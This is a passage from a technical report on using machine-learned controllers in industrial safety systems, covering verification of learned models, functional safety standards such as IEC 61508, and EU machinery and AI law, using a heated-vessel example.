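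When the pump slowed faster than in any training run, NAMAC classified some unsafe outcomes as safe. The discrepancy checker was switched off for these runs. Lin and colleagues expect it to catch such cases, but the "actual" fuel temperature it uses is an estimate from a learned twin. That twin and the network it helps check learned from the same simulator, so both could be wrong in the same case.

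Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024), in *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, reduce this risk by adding a test of whether current conditions resemble the training data. If the estimating network's uncertainty is too high, the checker treats the comparison as failed and recommends a shutdown. The checker also compares a second quantity, which sensors measure directly.

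Wang and colleagues then assessed how strongly people should believe that NAMAC gives correct advice. They used a Bayesian network, which combines degrees of belief in separate claims into one for the overall claim. For the development stage, they rated eight kinds of evidence as high, medium or low, and counted these as 100%, 70% and 20%. Only the tuning of the neural networks was rated high, and four kinds were rated low, including the validation of the reactor simulator and the testing of the complete system. The overall result was 70%. The rated evidence averages only about 53% by the published weights, but the total is higher because they assumed that the requirements and the structure of the system were fully adequate.

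For operation, with every check passing, the result was 79%. Almost all the remaining doubt concerns the discrepancy checker's two limits, to which the researchers assigned 90% each by their own judgement. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.9 by two factors of 0.99 for the coverage tests gives 0.79. Wang and colleagues say the method may give only a lower bound. Neither percentage is a measured success rate, and a safety case should not treat either as one. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it identifies missing evidence. For example, nobody had compared the simulator's peak fuel temperature with an experiment.

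### Automatic retraining in car-part factories

NAMAC's twins don't change during operation, but the system that Gu and colleagues describe retrains its models routinely. Their company, Liveline Technologies, has run the system since 2023 and manages more than 200 pairs of models on ten production lines. Each pair consists of a learned twin for one product and a controller trained in that twin by reinforcement learning.

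Once a week, software reviews every pair. It starts retraining if performance has fallen below the factory's threshold, if someone has changed the equipment, or if enough new data have accumulated. A new pair then has to pass several checks:

1. The data must include at least 1,000 samples and cover a suitable part of the product's permitted range. This check rejects 8–12% of data sets.
2. Several candidate twins compete on production runs held back from training. If the best one fails, the software selects new data and tries once more.
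3. Several candidate controllers train in the winning twin and compete in the same way.
4. The best new model must outperform the one in use and also meet fixed minimum standards.

A penalty for settings that differ from the operators' usual ones carries half the weight in a controller's score. In a six-month trial without this penalty at one factory, operators overrode 23% of the controllers that had passed every other test. The trial covered only 15 controllers, so the percentage is very uncertain.

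A conventional controller runs in parallel at all times and takes over if a candidate fails, or if the learned controller stops or requests a setting outside its range. Gu and colleagues describe no return to an earlier learned version. Such a rollback would help if the update itself was bad, so a plant should store each twin and controller together with their settings. Rollback would not help against drift. At the vessel, restoring the controller trained for a 20-second delay would bring back the error that retraining had corrected.

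Each product averaged 3.2 retraining cycles per quarter. Equipment or process changes triggered 68% of these cycles, and falling performance triggered the rest. The tests passed 78% of the retrained models and rejected the other 22%.

Gu and colleagues measured quality by process capability, the distance from the average result to the nearest permitted limit, divided by three standard deviations. It averaged 3.05 with a well-tuned conventional controller and between 3.37 and 3.81 with the learned one. They report a larger improvement, 28–45%, over no control at all, but the twin simulated that baseline, so any error in the twin affects the comparison. They also report no safety incidents attributed to the learned controllers, but they don't give operating hours, so a rate can't be calculated. All the figures come from the company's own records.

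### A retrained model is a new component

Retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, including in conditions the new data don't cover. The toy controller from the discussion of proofs set the heater's power to 60 − 10h₁ + 4h₂ per cent, and engineers could prove that the heater was off from 88 °C upwards. Suppose retraining changes the 10 to a 9. At 88 °C the power is now 60 − 72 + 16 = 4%, and the heater doesn't switch off until 88.8 °C, so the proof no longer holds. An operator would hardly notice the difference at 80 °C.

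Retraining also restarts the count of safe operating hours. At the rate Gu and colleagues report, each product would get about ten new models a year, so each model would run for only about five weeks.

Re-approval can still reuse evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as the tests of the trip. For a small network, software can repeat the proofs in minutes. Engineers also have to trace dependencies, because a change to the twin calls for new tests of any controller trained in it and any command check that uses it.

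*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates part of the approval of model updates. When the software detects drift, it adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. This reduces "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns from new data. The software then compares the old and new models' errors on the same recent readings. It repeats the comparison on many random selections of blocks of consecutive readings, to allow for correlation between neighbouring readings, and installs the new model only if the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

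In a simulation of metal 3D printing, this method followed the target more closely and broke fewer limits than the alternatives tested. But a comparison on recent readings can only show that the new model is better in recent conditions.

### Freeze the model, schedule updates or keep learning?

A frozen model is the easiest to assure because its operating hours accumulate, its proofs stay valid, and an attacker can't corrupt it through new training data. But as the plant changes, it stops matching the model. This is acceptable where maintenance can restore the equipment. For example, if the vessel's controller has passed its tests for delays of up to 40 seconds, the owner can have the heater cleaned whenever the delay reaches 30 seconds, which is better than retraining the controller to work with a dirty heater.

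Scheduled updates suit changes that maintenance can't undo, such as a new product or a rebuilt vessel. Engineers train a new version, repeat the tests, and introduce it in stages while keeping the old one available. Faster drift requires more frequent updates. If the delay grew by 5 seconds a month and nobody cleaned the heater, a model updated every three months could be off by 15 seconds, which corresponds to 3 °C at full power. Liveline's weekly reviews and automatic approval shorten the interval between updates. This approach is reasonable where a bad model mostly means scrapped parts, but on hazardous equipment an engineer should approve each version.

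Continual learning responds to drift fastest. In Lippi's simulations of an oscillator, a fixed network drifted away from the intended path after deployment, while one that kept learning within bounds stayed close to it. Lippi recommends that learning be much slower than the plant's own response, so that the controller doesn't react to the effects of its latest adjustment. One simulated oscillator is weak evidence for letting a controller learn on hazardous equipment, and EU machinery rules single out safety components whose behaviour evolves on its own.

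The best case for continual learning is when engineers can check in advance everything the controller could become. Suppose the vessel's controller has a fixed rule with one adjustable number, its estimate of the heater's delay, which can vary only between 10 and 40 seconds. The controller cuts full power early enough for the heat still on its way to bring the liquid to 80 °C. The worst combination is an estimate of 10 seconds when the real delay is 40. The power should then be cut at 78 °C, but because the controller decides only every 10 seconds, it might not act until just under 80 °C. The remaining heat would add 8 °C, leaving the liquid below 88 °C, well short of the trip.

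Engineers can approve that whole range once, and a bad measurement can't push the controller outside it. There is no comparably simple check for a network that can change thousands of weights. The approval holds only while the real delay stays within the range. If the delay exceeds 40 seconds, the fallback should take over until a technician has cleaned the heater.

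## What do functional safety standards allow?

Functional safety standards leave a plant's owner fairly free to choose how normal control works, but they are strict about protection. They allow the owner of the heated vessel to use a learned controller if the trip is independent and the safety analysis assumes a realistic number of controller failures. A learned trip is much harder to justify. The edition of IEC 61508 in force in December 2026 contains no complete method for approving one, and drafts of the next edition provide a clear route only for some kinds of model.

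### How IEC 61508 works

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. The current edition dates from 2010. The draft first part of the next edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), organises safety work as a lifecycle from first concept to decommissioning.

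Hazard and risk analysis comes early in this lifecycle. For the vessel, engineers would list the events that could heat the liquid to 110 °C, such as a slipped thermometer or a heater stuck at full power, and estimate how often the liquid would reach that temperature without protection. If they estimate once in ten years, the vessel needs protection that makes damage 100 times rarer to meet the owner's limit of once in 1,000 years.

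Engineers next allocate that factor of 100 among protective measures, which needn't all be electronic. If a thermal fuse works nine times out of ten and fails independently of the trip, it supplies a factor of 10 and the trip must supply the other 10. Without a fuse, the trip must supply the whole factor, so it may fail on at most 1% of demands (the occasions when it has to act). For a function that rarely has to act, a failure probability between 0.1% and 1% corresponds to SIL 2. The owner's analysis, not the standard, determines which level a vessel needs, so underestimating the demand rate leads to a trip that is too weak.

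Hardware fails at random as it wears out, and engineers can estimate how often from component records. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, software or procedures. If a programmer sets a temperature trip to 195 °C instead of 95 °C, it will fail every time it is needed, and so will a second trip running the same program.

IEC 61508 treats the probability of systematic failures as generally impossible to estimate, so it requires precautions based on industrial experience instead. Developers who meet all the requirements may claim that the safety function has reached its numerical target. Systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4, expresses how much confidence the precautions justify. A temperature transmitter with SC 2 can normally be used only in functions up to SIL 2, however rarely its hardware fails. The lowest failure rate that developers may claim for any single system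 is one failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours of continuous operation.

This arrangement makes machine learning difficult to approve. Developers whose methods can't meet the requirements can't make the claim, even if their software does well in tests.

### Why learned software fits badly

Part 3 of the standard covers software. Developers specify what the software must do, design modules to do it, test the modules separately and together, and trace each requirement to its code and test. This is easy for a conventional trip. If the requirement is to cut the power at 95 °C, one line of code compares the temperature with that limit, and a test feeds in 96 °C to check that the power is cut.

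In a learned trip, training examples would replace much of that specification. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, describes such functions as "less specification-driven and more driven by observation of the data". Reviewers can ask whether the examples include a self-heating liquid, but they have no complete statement of correct behaviour to check the network against.

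In a network with thousands of weights, nobody can trace a requirement to the ones that implement it. Even in the toy controller discussed earlier, whether the heater is off at 88 °C depends on every number in the formula. Code review can also miss faults in the weights, because the program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplication and addition. A reviewer could approve every line of it for a network that never trips.

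Part 3 also covers the tools that developers use, because a faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program. A digital twin used to train a learned trip can likewise introduce errors into it, so engineers would have to justify relying on the twin. IEC's summary of the new part 3 (2026) lists an annex with new requirements for development tools.

The 2010 edition hardly mentions AI. One of its tables recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. According to TR 5469, some other functional safety standards forbid AI outright.

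### Standards for process plants and machinery

IEC intends IEC 61508 partly as a basis for industry-specific standards. Chemical plants and refineries mostly use IEC 61511, which separates the "basic process control system" from the "safety instrumented system". At the vessel, the PLC and its controllers make up the basic process control system, and the independent trip is the safety instrumented system. The current collection, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), still contains the 2016 text of IEC 61511 part 1 with a 2017 amendment.

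Machine builders commonly choose between ISO 13849, which grades safety functions by performance levels from a to e, and IEC 62061, which uses SILs. IEC (2021) extended IEC 62061 to non-electrical technologies and aligned its definitions with those of IEC 61508. A builder of factory vehicles would therefore use much the same concepts as a chemical engineer, although some of the terms differ.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

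TR 5469 was the first attempt by the international committees to fit AI into this framework. India adopted it unchanged as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It offers an example of a classification with two scales. Usage levels describe how the AI bears on safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make automatic decisions | A learned trip |
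| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A learned check on the trip's thermometer |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system whose resulting function can decide automatically | Machine learning that helps choose the trip temperature |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety system whose resulting function can't decide automatically | Machine learning that helps design a display of the trip's condition |
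| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The learned heater controller |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it | A forecast of the electricity bill |

The other scale has three technology classes, based on how fully a model can meet existing standards. Developers can build and review a Class I model entirely under those standards. For Class II, the standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify extra methods to fill the gap. For Class III, TR 5469 states that no adequate set of methods was known when it was published.

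Engineers may be able to treat a neural network as Class I rather than Class III if they can analyse and verify its learned parameters after training. This is plausible for the toy controller, but not for a network that recognises people in camera images. One component can also contain elements of different classes, since the software libraries that run a network may be Class I when the network itself is Class II or III.

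The classification allows components at levels A1 to C to learn only during development, and only Level D components may keep learning in operation. Read strictly, this rules out even the vessel controller whose single adjustable number is its estimate of the heater's delay. Engineers could reply that they have approved every value the number can take, so the controller is ordinary adaptive control. TR 5469 wouldn't settle the argument, because it is a technical report and contains no requirements that a product could be certified against.

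### Four uses on the vessel

If a learned program recommends a target temperature of 92 °C and the operator accepts, the liquid will run only 3 °C below the trip temperature. The advice is therefore Level C, even though a person has to approve it. Advice on when to order more liquid would be Level D.

Normal control is also Level C. TR 5469's example of this level is a technique that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system. Being outside the trip therefore doesn't make every controller acceptable. If the controller is a large, opaque network in Class III, TR 5469 offers no adequate methods for it, even at Level C.

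The owner could choose a network small enough to verify, or try to reach Level D by restricting the controller so tightly that its mistakes can't cause demands. The conventional monitor that switches the vessel to its fallback at 87 °C comes close to doing this. The number of demands then depends on the monitor and the fallback, so engineers have to show that both are dependable.

The level of a diagnostic monitor depends on what it is connected to. A detector that caps the heater at half power when readings look unfamiliar is part of normal control, which is Level C. A learned program inside the trip that warns technicians of a drifting thermometer is Level A2. It needs more scrutiny if the trip's reliability calculation depends on the program finding most such faults, and less if a yearly inspection would find them anyway. IEC's summary of the new part 2 (2026) lists new requirements for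 diagnostic functions, which would be relevant here.

A learned trip is Level A1. For a Class II model, TR 5469 suggests examining three stages: collecting the data, learning from them, and producing outputs in operation. At each stage, engineers decide which properties they need, choose methods to achieve them and set acceptance criteria. They then combine the results in an argument, which can be a safety case. The procedure resembles the AMLAS method described earlier, and it would take a lot of work for a learned trip that replaces a single check against 95 °C.

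### AI in the third edition of IEC 61508

The 2025 draft of part 1 calls the three classes "software technology classes". It applies to Class I software, and to Class II software if developers also meet ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not to Class III software. TS 22440 is a technical specification in several parts that is to succeed TR 5469. According to ISO/IEC, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. The draft of part 1 lets engineers apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. This could mislead buyers, because a supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor for a network that has no SIL.

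IEC's 2025 draft of part 3, the software part, applies to Classes I, II and III and sets no condition for Classes II and III. The notes to the scope clause refer to TR 5469 and TS 22440 only for "further details". Taken literally, the software part would therefore cover models that the general part leaves out.

This looks more like unfinished editing than a decision to admit Class III. The foreword limits the draft's treatment of AI to citing outside guidance, and the two parts cite different clause numbers for the same definitions. One of the clause numbers cited in part 1 points to a definition about checking software tools in IEC's draft of part 4 (2025).

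IEC registered the final draft of part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November. National committees approve or reject a final draft as it stands, so IEC had largely settled the technical content by then. IEC's summary of the new part 1 (2026) mentions a clarification on AI by technology class but doesn't name the classes. The summary of part 3 no longer lists AI among the main changes. Until IEC publishes the full text, owners would be wise to plan on the narrower scope in the draft of part 1.

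As of early December 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the published edition. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its successor. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Anyone designing a Class II trip now has to work partly from drafts.

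### Learned control with an independent trip

The usual solution is to keep the learned controller outside the safety function and rely on an independent trip. The expected number of hazardous events per year is then

H = D × P

where D is the number of demands per year and P is the probability that the trip fails on a demand. Suppose P is 0.5%. With a conventional controller that causes one demand in ten years, H is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or one event in 2,000 years. That meets the owner's limit of one in 1,000.

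Now suppose a learned controller saves energy but causes one demand a year. H rises to 0.005, or one event in 200 years. The trip is unchanged, but damage is ten times more likely and H is five times the target. To restore the original figure, the owner would need another layer of protection or a trip that fails on only 0.05% of demands, which is in the SIL 3 range. The hazard analysis therefore has to be repeated when a learned controller replaces a conventional one, even if the trip stays the same.

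The formula also stops working when demands become frequent, because P is an average over time. Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. A fault then stays hidden for about six months, so the trip is out of action 0.5% of the time. If demands arrive at random, and each fault is repaired after a test or an accident reveals it, a more exact formula is

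H = λ [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

where λ is the number of hidden faults per year and T is the time between tests in years.

| Demands per year | Events per year from D × P | Events per year from the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0037 |
| 12 | 0.0600 | 0.0092 |

If a demand occurs every month, almost every hidden fault will be followed by a demand before the next test. The event rate therefore approaches the fault rate of 0.01 a year, but can't exceed it.

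IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand only up to one demand a year. For more frequent demands, it grades the trip by dangerous failures per hour. One hidden fault in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range. If the controller became less reliable and caused more than one demand a year, the trip would therefore drop from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1, even with the same parts and yearly test.

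### How much credit normal control can have

Under IEC 61511, an owner may not assume that the normal control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years, unless that system itself meets the standard. An assumed rate of one demand in ten years is just within this limit. An owner whose learned controller had run for 30 years without a demand still couldn't use a rate of one demand in 50 years in the analysis.

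The limit is the lowest rate that can be claimed, not a default value. IEC 61508 has a similar limit, and under it the claimed rate should be based on operating experience, reliability analysis or industry data. A newly trained controller has no operating experience, and industry data on conventional controllers are weak evidence of how it will perform. A cautious owner would start with a much higher rate, perhaps one demand a year, and lower it as evidence accumulates.

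Normal control can also count as a layer of protection, but IEC 61511 limits the credit for it to a tenfold reduction in risk. At the vessel, a monitor and fallback with full credit would reduce demands from one a year to one every ten years, which would restore the original risk. They qualify for the credit only if they are independent of whatever made the learned controller fail, so a shared thermometer, for example, would disqualify them.

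The trip must also be independent of the controller, because multiplying D by P assumes that the two fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose 1% of demands have a cause that also disables the trip. With one demand in ten years, H becomes 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005), or about 0.0015, which is three times the original figure and above the owner's limit.

The controller and the trip can still fail from a shared cause even if their sensors and wiring are separate. If mineral scale lengthens the heater's delay beyond 75 seconds, the controller will overshoot. The trip will act at 95 °C as designed, but heat already on its way to the liquid will raise it past 110 °C and cause the damage the trip was meant to prevent. Engineers could introduce this weakness by using the same twin to train the controller and to choose the trip temperature, because an error in the twin's delay would affect both.

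### Should a safety function contain a learned component?

The vessel's trip should not use a learned component. A thermometer and a relay can detect the hazard directly, an engineer can specify their behaviour in one sentence, and a technician can test them in minutes. Their failure rates are known from long records of similar parts. A learned trip would need other evidence that it meets the same 0.5% failure rate. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 600 correct responses in a row under realistic conditions.

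Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for simple protection around a learned component applies here too. If the trip is also learned, perhaps from data produced by the same twin, the owner loses the one part of the system that doesn't depend on the model being right.

The argument for allowing learned components is that simple sensors can't recognise some hazards, such as when a factory vehicle has to tell people from boxes. According to TR 5469, AI matters in safety functions because it could offer new ways to reduce risk. A learned detector should be compared with the protection the site would otherwise have. That may be a tired driver or a painted line on the floor, and even an imperfect detector could be safer than either.

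Learned components can also add to existing protection without replacing any of it. At the vessel, a learned monitor could detect liquid warming faster than expected from the heater's power and cut the power early. It could trigger a shutdown but never prevent one, and the owner would claim no credit for it when choosing the trip's SIL. TR 5469 places AI of this kind in Level C, provided its failure wouldn't make the risk unacceptable. The main drawback would be false alarms. With error rates like those of the detectors described earlier, they would shut the vessel down so often that it would hardly ever run.

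If the monitor proved useful, the owner might later want to claim some risk reduction for it. A modest claim is much easier to test than a SIL. Fourteen successes in 14 representative trials would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the monitor misses fewer than one dangerous event in five. If its misses were unrelated to failures of the trip, that would reduce hazardous events from 0.0005 a year to 0.0001. A simple calculation of heat supplied and temperature gained might work as well, though, and the owner should try that before training a network.

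## What do the law and official guidance require of factories and critical infrastructure?

Manufacturers must obey the law, but following a technical standard is usually voluntary because they may show in other ways that a machine is safe. The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers machines, and its AI Act covers certain uses of AI, including some in water and power networks. As of early December 2026, the main duties these laws create for learned components do not yet apply, but engineers are already designing equipment that will have to meet them.

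### Machines and their safety components

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), numbered 2023/1230, sets health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A company that builds a machine for its own use has the legal duties of a manufacturer.

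A machine normally has linked parts, a drive system and at least one part that moves. The heated vessel has only a heater and thermometers, so it probably isn't a machine. Adding a motor-driven stirrer would probably make it one. Suppose the vessel has a stirrer, and overheated liquid could scald the staff.

The regulation defines a safety component as "a physical or digital component, including software", that is intended to perform a safety function and is sold separately. Its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A separately sold program for the vessel's trip would qualify, but the learned heater controller would not, because its purpose is to make the product.

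Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside assessor must take part for six categories. Four are conventional products such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components, and systems built into machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For a built-in system, the outside assessor examines only that system and not the rest of the machine. A builder who buys a component that has already passed doesn't need a second assessment just to install it.

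### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

Many learned components stop learning before installation, and the regulation doesn't specify whether "self-evolving" includes them. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does because their behaviour came from training, and even a frozen network can be complex and unpredictable. The preamble gives this view some support. In it, the European Union justifies outside assessment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can be both opaque and dependent on its data.

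But the wording favours the narrower reading. The preamble excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model clearly meets the first condition, but the second is arguable because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line. The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour during a machine's life, which suggests behaviour that can change after the sale. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches".

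A frozen model therefore probably falls outside the two categories, though a court could decide otherwise. Intertek, which sells help with compliance, has a commercial interest in the broader reading. Even so, the maker of a trip that uses a frozen model might choose an outside assessment rather than risk finding out after launch that it was compulsory.

A trip that retrains itself at the plant is self-evolving on either reading. If the manufacturer instead retrains the trip once a year, tests it and issues a new version, the trip is closer to a frozen model, because people decide on each change.

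A frozen model may still need a special assessment procedure. The regulation has a separate list of products with their own assessment rules. It includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, whether or not either uses machine learning. A machine-learning person detector on a factory vehicle would normally belong on that list.

### Duties for ordinary controllers

The heater controller is part of the vessel's control system, but it isn't a safety component. Some requirements apply to all control systems, and others apply only to those that have self-evolving behaviour and are designed to operate with some autonomy.

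| Requirement | Control systems covered | Example at the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the control logic must not create a hazardous situation | All | The trip cuts the power if the controller overheats the liquid |
| The machine must not change its own settings in a hazardous way, even while learning | All | The controller's estimate of the heater's delay stays between 10 and 40 seconds |
| Loss of a network connection must not create a hazardous situation | All | The fallback takes over when commands stop arriving |
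| The version history of safety software must be available for five years after each upload | All | A record of every program installed in the trip |
| The machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving | The PLC rejects powers outside the agreed range |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for one year | Self-evolving | A record of each decision by a learned trip |
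| It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe | Self-evolving | Engineers can replace the learned model at any time |

Keeping the data takes little storage. A learned trip that made a decision every ten seconds would produce about 3.2 million records a year, or about 315 megabytes at 100 bytes each.

Adding a learned controller to an existing machine can create new duties for its owner. In the earlier example, the vessel needed another layer of protection because its learned controller placed more demands on the trip. If the manufacturer hadn't planned for such a controller, and adding the protection means altering the existing safety control system, the owner has made a "substantial modification". The owner must then carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements. Retraining that the manufacturer planned from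 the start isn't a substantial modification, but the original risk assessment has to cover it.

### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment, or because the act lists its use. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of high-risk systems have duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

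Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. Under the original act, a manufacturer would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation for the same learned trip. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

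Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, point out that manufacturers need a risk assessment in the meantime even where no such standard exists.

The 2026 regulation also redefined "safety component" for the AI Act to include any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety", whatever its purpose. AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation is otherwise excluded. This definition is broader than the Machinery Regulation's, which requires an intended safety function.

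The vessel's controller is hard to classify under this test because it is meant to save energy, but its failure can overheat the liquid. The owner could argue that the trip prevents any danger, while a regulator could answer that the trip fails on 0.5% of demands. The definition doesn't specify whether to judge a component with or without the protection around it. The answer hardly matters for an ordinary stirred vessel, because the controller is high-risk only if the vessel also needs outside assessment, which it normally doesn't.

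The meaning of "self-evolving" could affect whether a frozen learned trip needs an outside assessor, and may therefore also determine whether the trip has to meet the new AI requirements in 2028.

### A learned controller in a water or power network

Suppose a water company uses a learned controller to choose pump speeds and save electricity. The company can't rely on the argument about outside assessment, because water supply is a listed use. The controller's classification then depends on whether it is a safety component. Running the pumps too hard could burst a main, and running them too slowly could lower the pressure enough for dirty water to seep into the pipes. The company should therefore treat the controller as high-risk unless conventional protection reliably prevents both outcomes.

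The same test applies to electricity. A controller that can cut off power to a district where people depend on medical equipment at home is much more likely to qualify than one that only decides when to charge a battery, which may endanger nobody.

Duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027, eight months before the deadline for machinery. A provider may argue that a particular system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system. The change for machinery, as worded, doesn't exempt the water company either, even though a pump is a machine. It covers only AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product, so a controller that is high-risk because of its use in the water supply remains under the full AI Act.

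The act also sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. If the water company trained its controller in a twin, much of that data came from simulation, so an inaccurate twin could cause legal as well as technical problems.

According to the European Union, outside assessment for listed uses currently applies only to biometric systems, so the provider of the water controller would do its own assessment. It is odd that a self-learning trip on one machine needs an outside assessor when a controller that affects a whole city's water doesn't.

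Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private water company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the new duties. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on new data to correct drift would count as a significant change. If it did, the company would have to comply in full, which would give it a reason to leave an outdated model in place.

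### Does the change weaken protection for workers?

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes moving the AI rules for machinery. In Social Europe, it gives the hypothetical example of a warehouse forklift with AI meant to brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise one of the driver's colleagues, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

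The unions argue that machinery now has no equivalent AI-specific law and may not have one until August 2028. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard is only a way to meet a legal requirement and can't add protections missing from the law. The unions also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could one day exclude systems like the forklift's brake. A brake meant to prevent collisions clearly qualifies under the present definition.

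Part of this objection goes too far. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment of some learned safety systems and require their decision data to be kept for a year. But these protections cover the forklift only if its AI is "self-evolving", and a frozen person detector probably isn't. The unions are also right that the rules on control systems don't include criteria for training data like those in the AI Act.

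The gap before August 2028 is due more to the postponement than to the move. The 2026 regulation delayed the AI Act's duties for all AI in products until that date, a year later than planned, so they would not have applied to machinery any sooner if it had stayed under the act. The move matters more if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules. The AI Act's duties would have started automatically, but the new ones depend on a legal act that the Commission still has to adopt. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block that act.

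The legislators say they reorganised the duties without lowering protection. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the change removes overlaps while ensuring an equivalent level of health and safety. Members approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The final text requires protection consistent with the AI Act and sets the deadline to avoid a legal gap. EUROGIP agrees that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, but says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The German occupational safety body KAN notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

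Industry mainly argued that two sets of rules for one machine would add cost and make European companies less competitive. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026), from the organisers of an industrial trade fair, reports that business leaders appealed to the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who promised to free industrial AI from overly restrictive rules. It adds that the duties don't disappear.

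A single assessment saves money, especially for small companies. The unions reply that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and the preamble to the 2026 regulation confirms that companies could build AI checks into their existing risk and quality procedures. Neither side gives figures for the cost of double assessment or the number of accidents it might prevent.

### Guidance for operators

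The joint guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 is more practical than the two laws, but the agencies state that following it is voluntary and that it doesn't override existing legal duties. The agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The recommended tests follow much the same order as the stages described earlier, from rough simulations through hardware-in-the-loop tests to the working plant. The guidance sets no pass marks, so operators have to choose their own.

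Besides limits on active control without a human in the loop, the agencies recommend points for human intervention if AI changes the control logic itself. Safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the equipment's state would trigger the intervention. The thresholds for returning to a system without AI can be based on performance as well as safety. For the vessel, the system might switch back if batches take 10% longer than under the fallback controller.

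Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity that distinguishes the AI from people and other machines. If the vessel's log listed every command under "PLC", an investigator couldn't tell whether the learned controller, the fallback or an operator had set the power.

The agencies advise against using large language models for safety decisions because their output may include invented information. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so a model may answer the same question differently each time, and one correct response to a simulated emergency is weak evidence that the next response will be correct.

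Some of the most useful guidance is about contracts. Buyers should ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. They should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. A plant needs to agree on these terms before it buys the equipment, because it may have little bargaining power afterwards.

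General safety rules can also apply to learned control without mentioning it. In the United States, a 1992 federal workplace safety rule on highly hazardous chemicals requires employers to consider how a change in process technology would affect safety before they make it. Replacing a conventional controller with a learned one would normally be such a change. Japan has more specific guidance. In 2020, the government bodies responsible for industry, labour and fire safety issued guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety, with examples such as detecting abnormal conditions and optimising plant operation.

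## How do energy and transport regulators assess learned components?

Energy and transport regulators rarely approve a learned component by itself. They approve a reactor, ship, train or aircraft, and a company that wants to use machine learning in it has to show that the whole system stays safe. The owner of the heated vessel can rely on a trip that turns off the heater, because the vessel is safe with its heater off. Shutting down an aircraft in flight or a power grid doesn't make it safe, so their operators need other ways to make up for a learned component's bad decision.

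### Nuclear power

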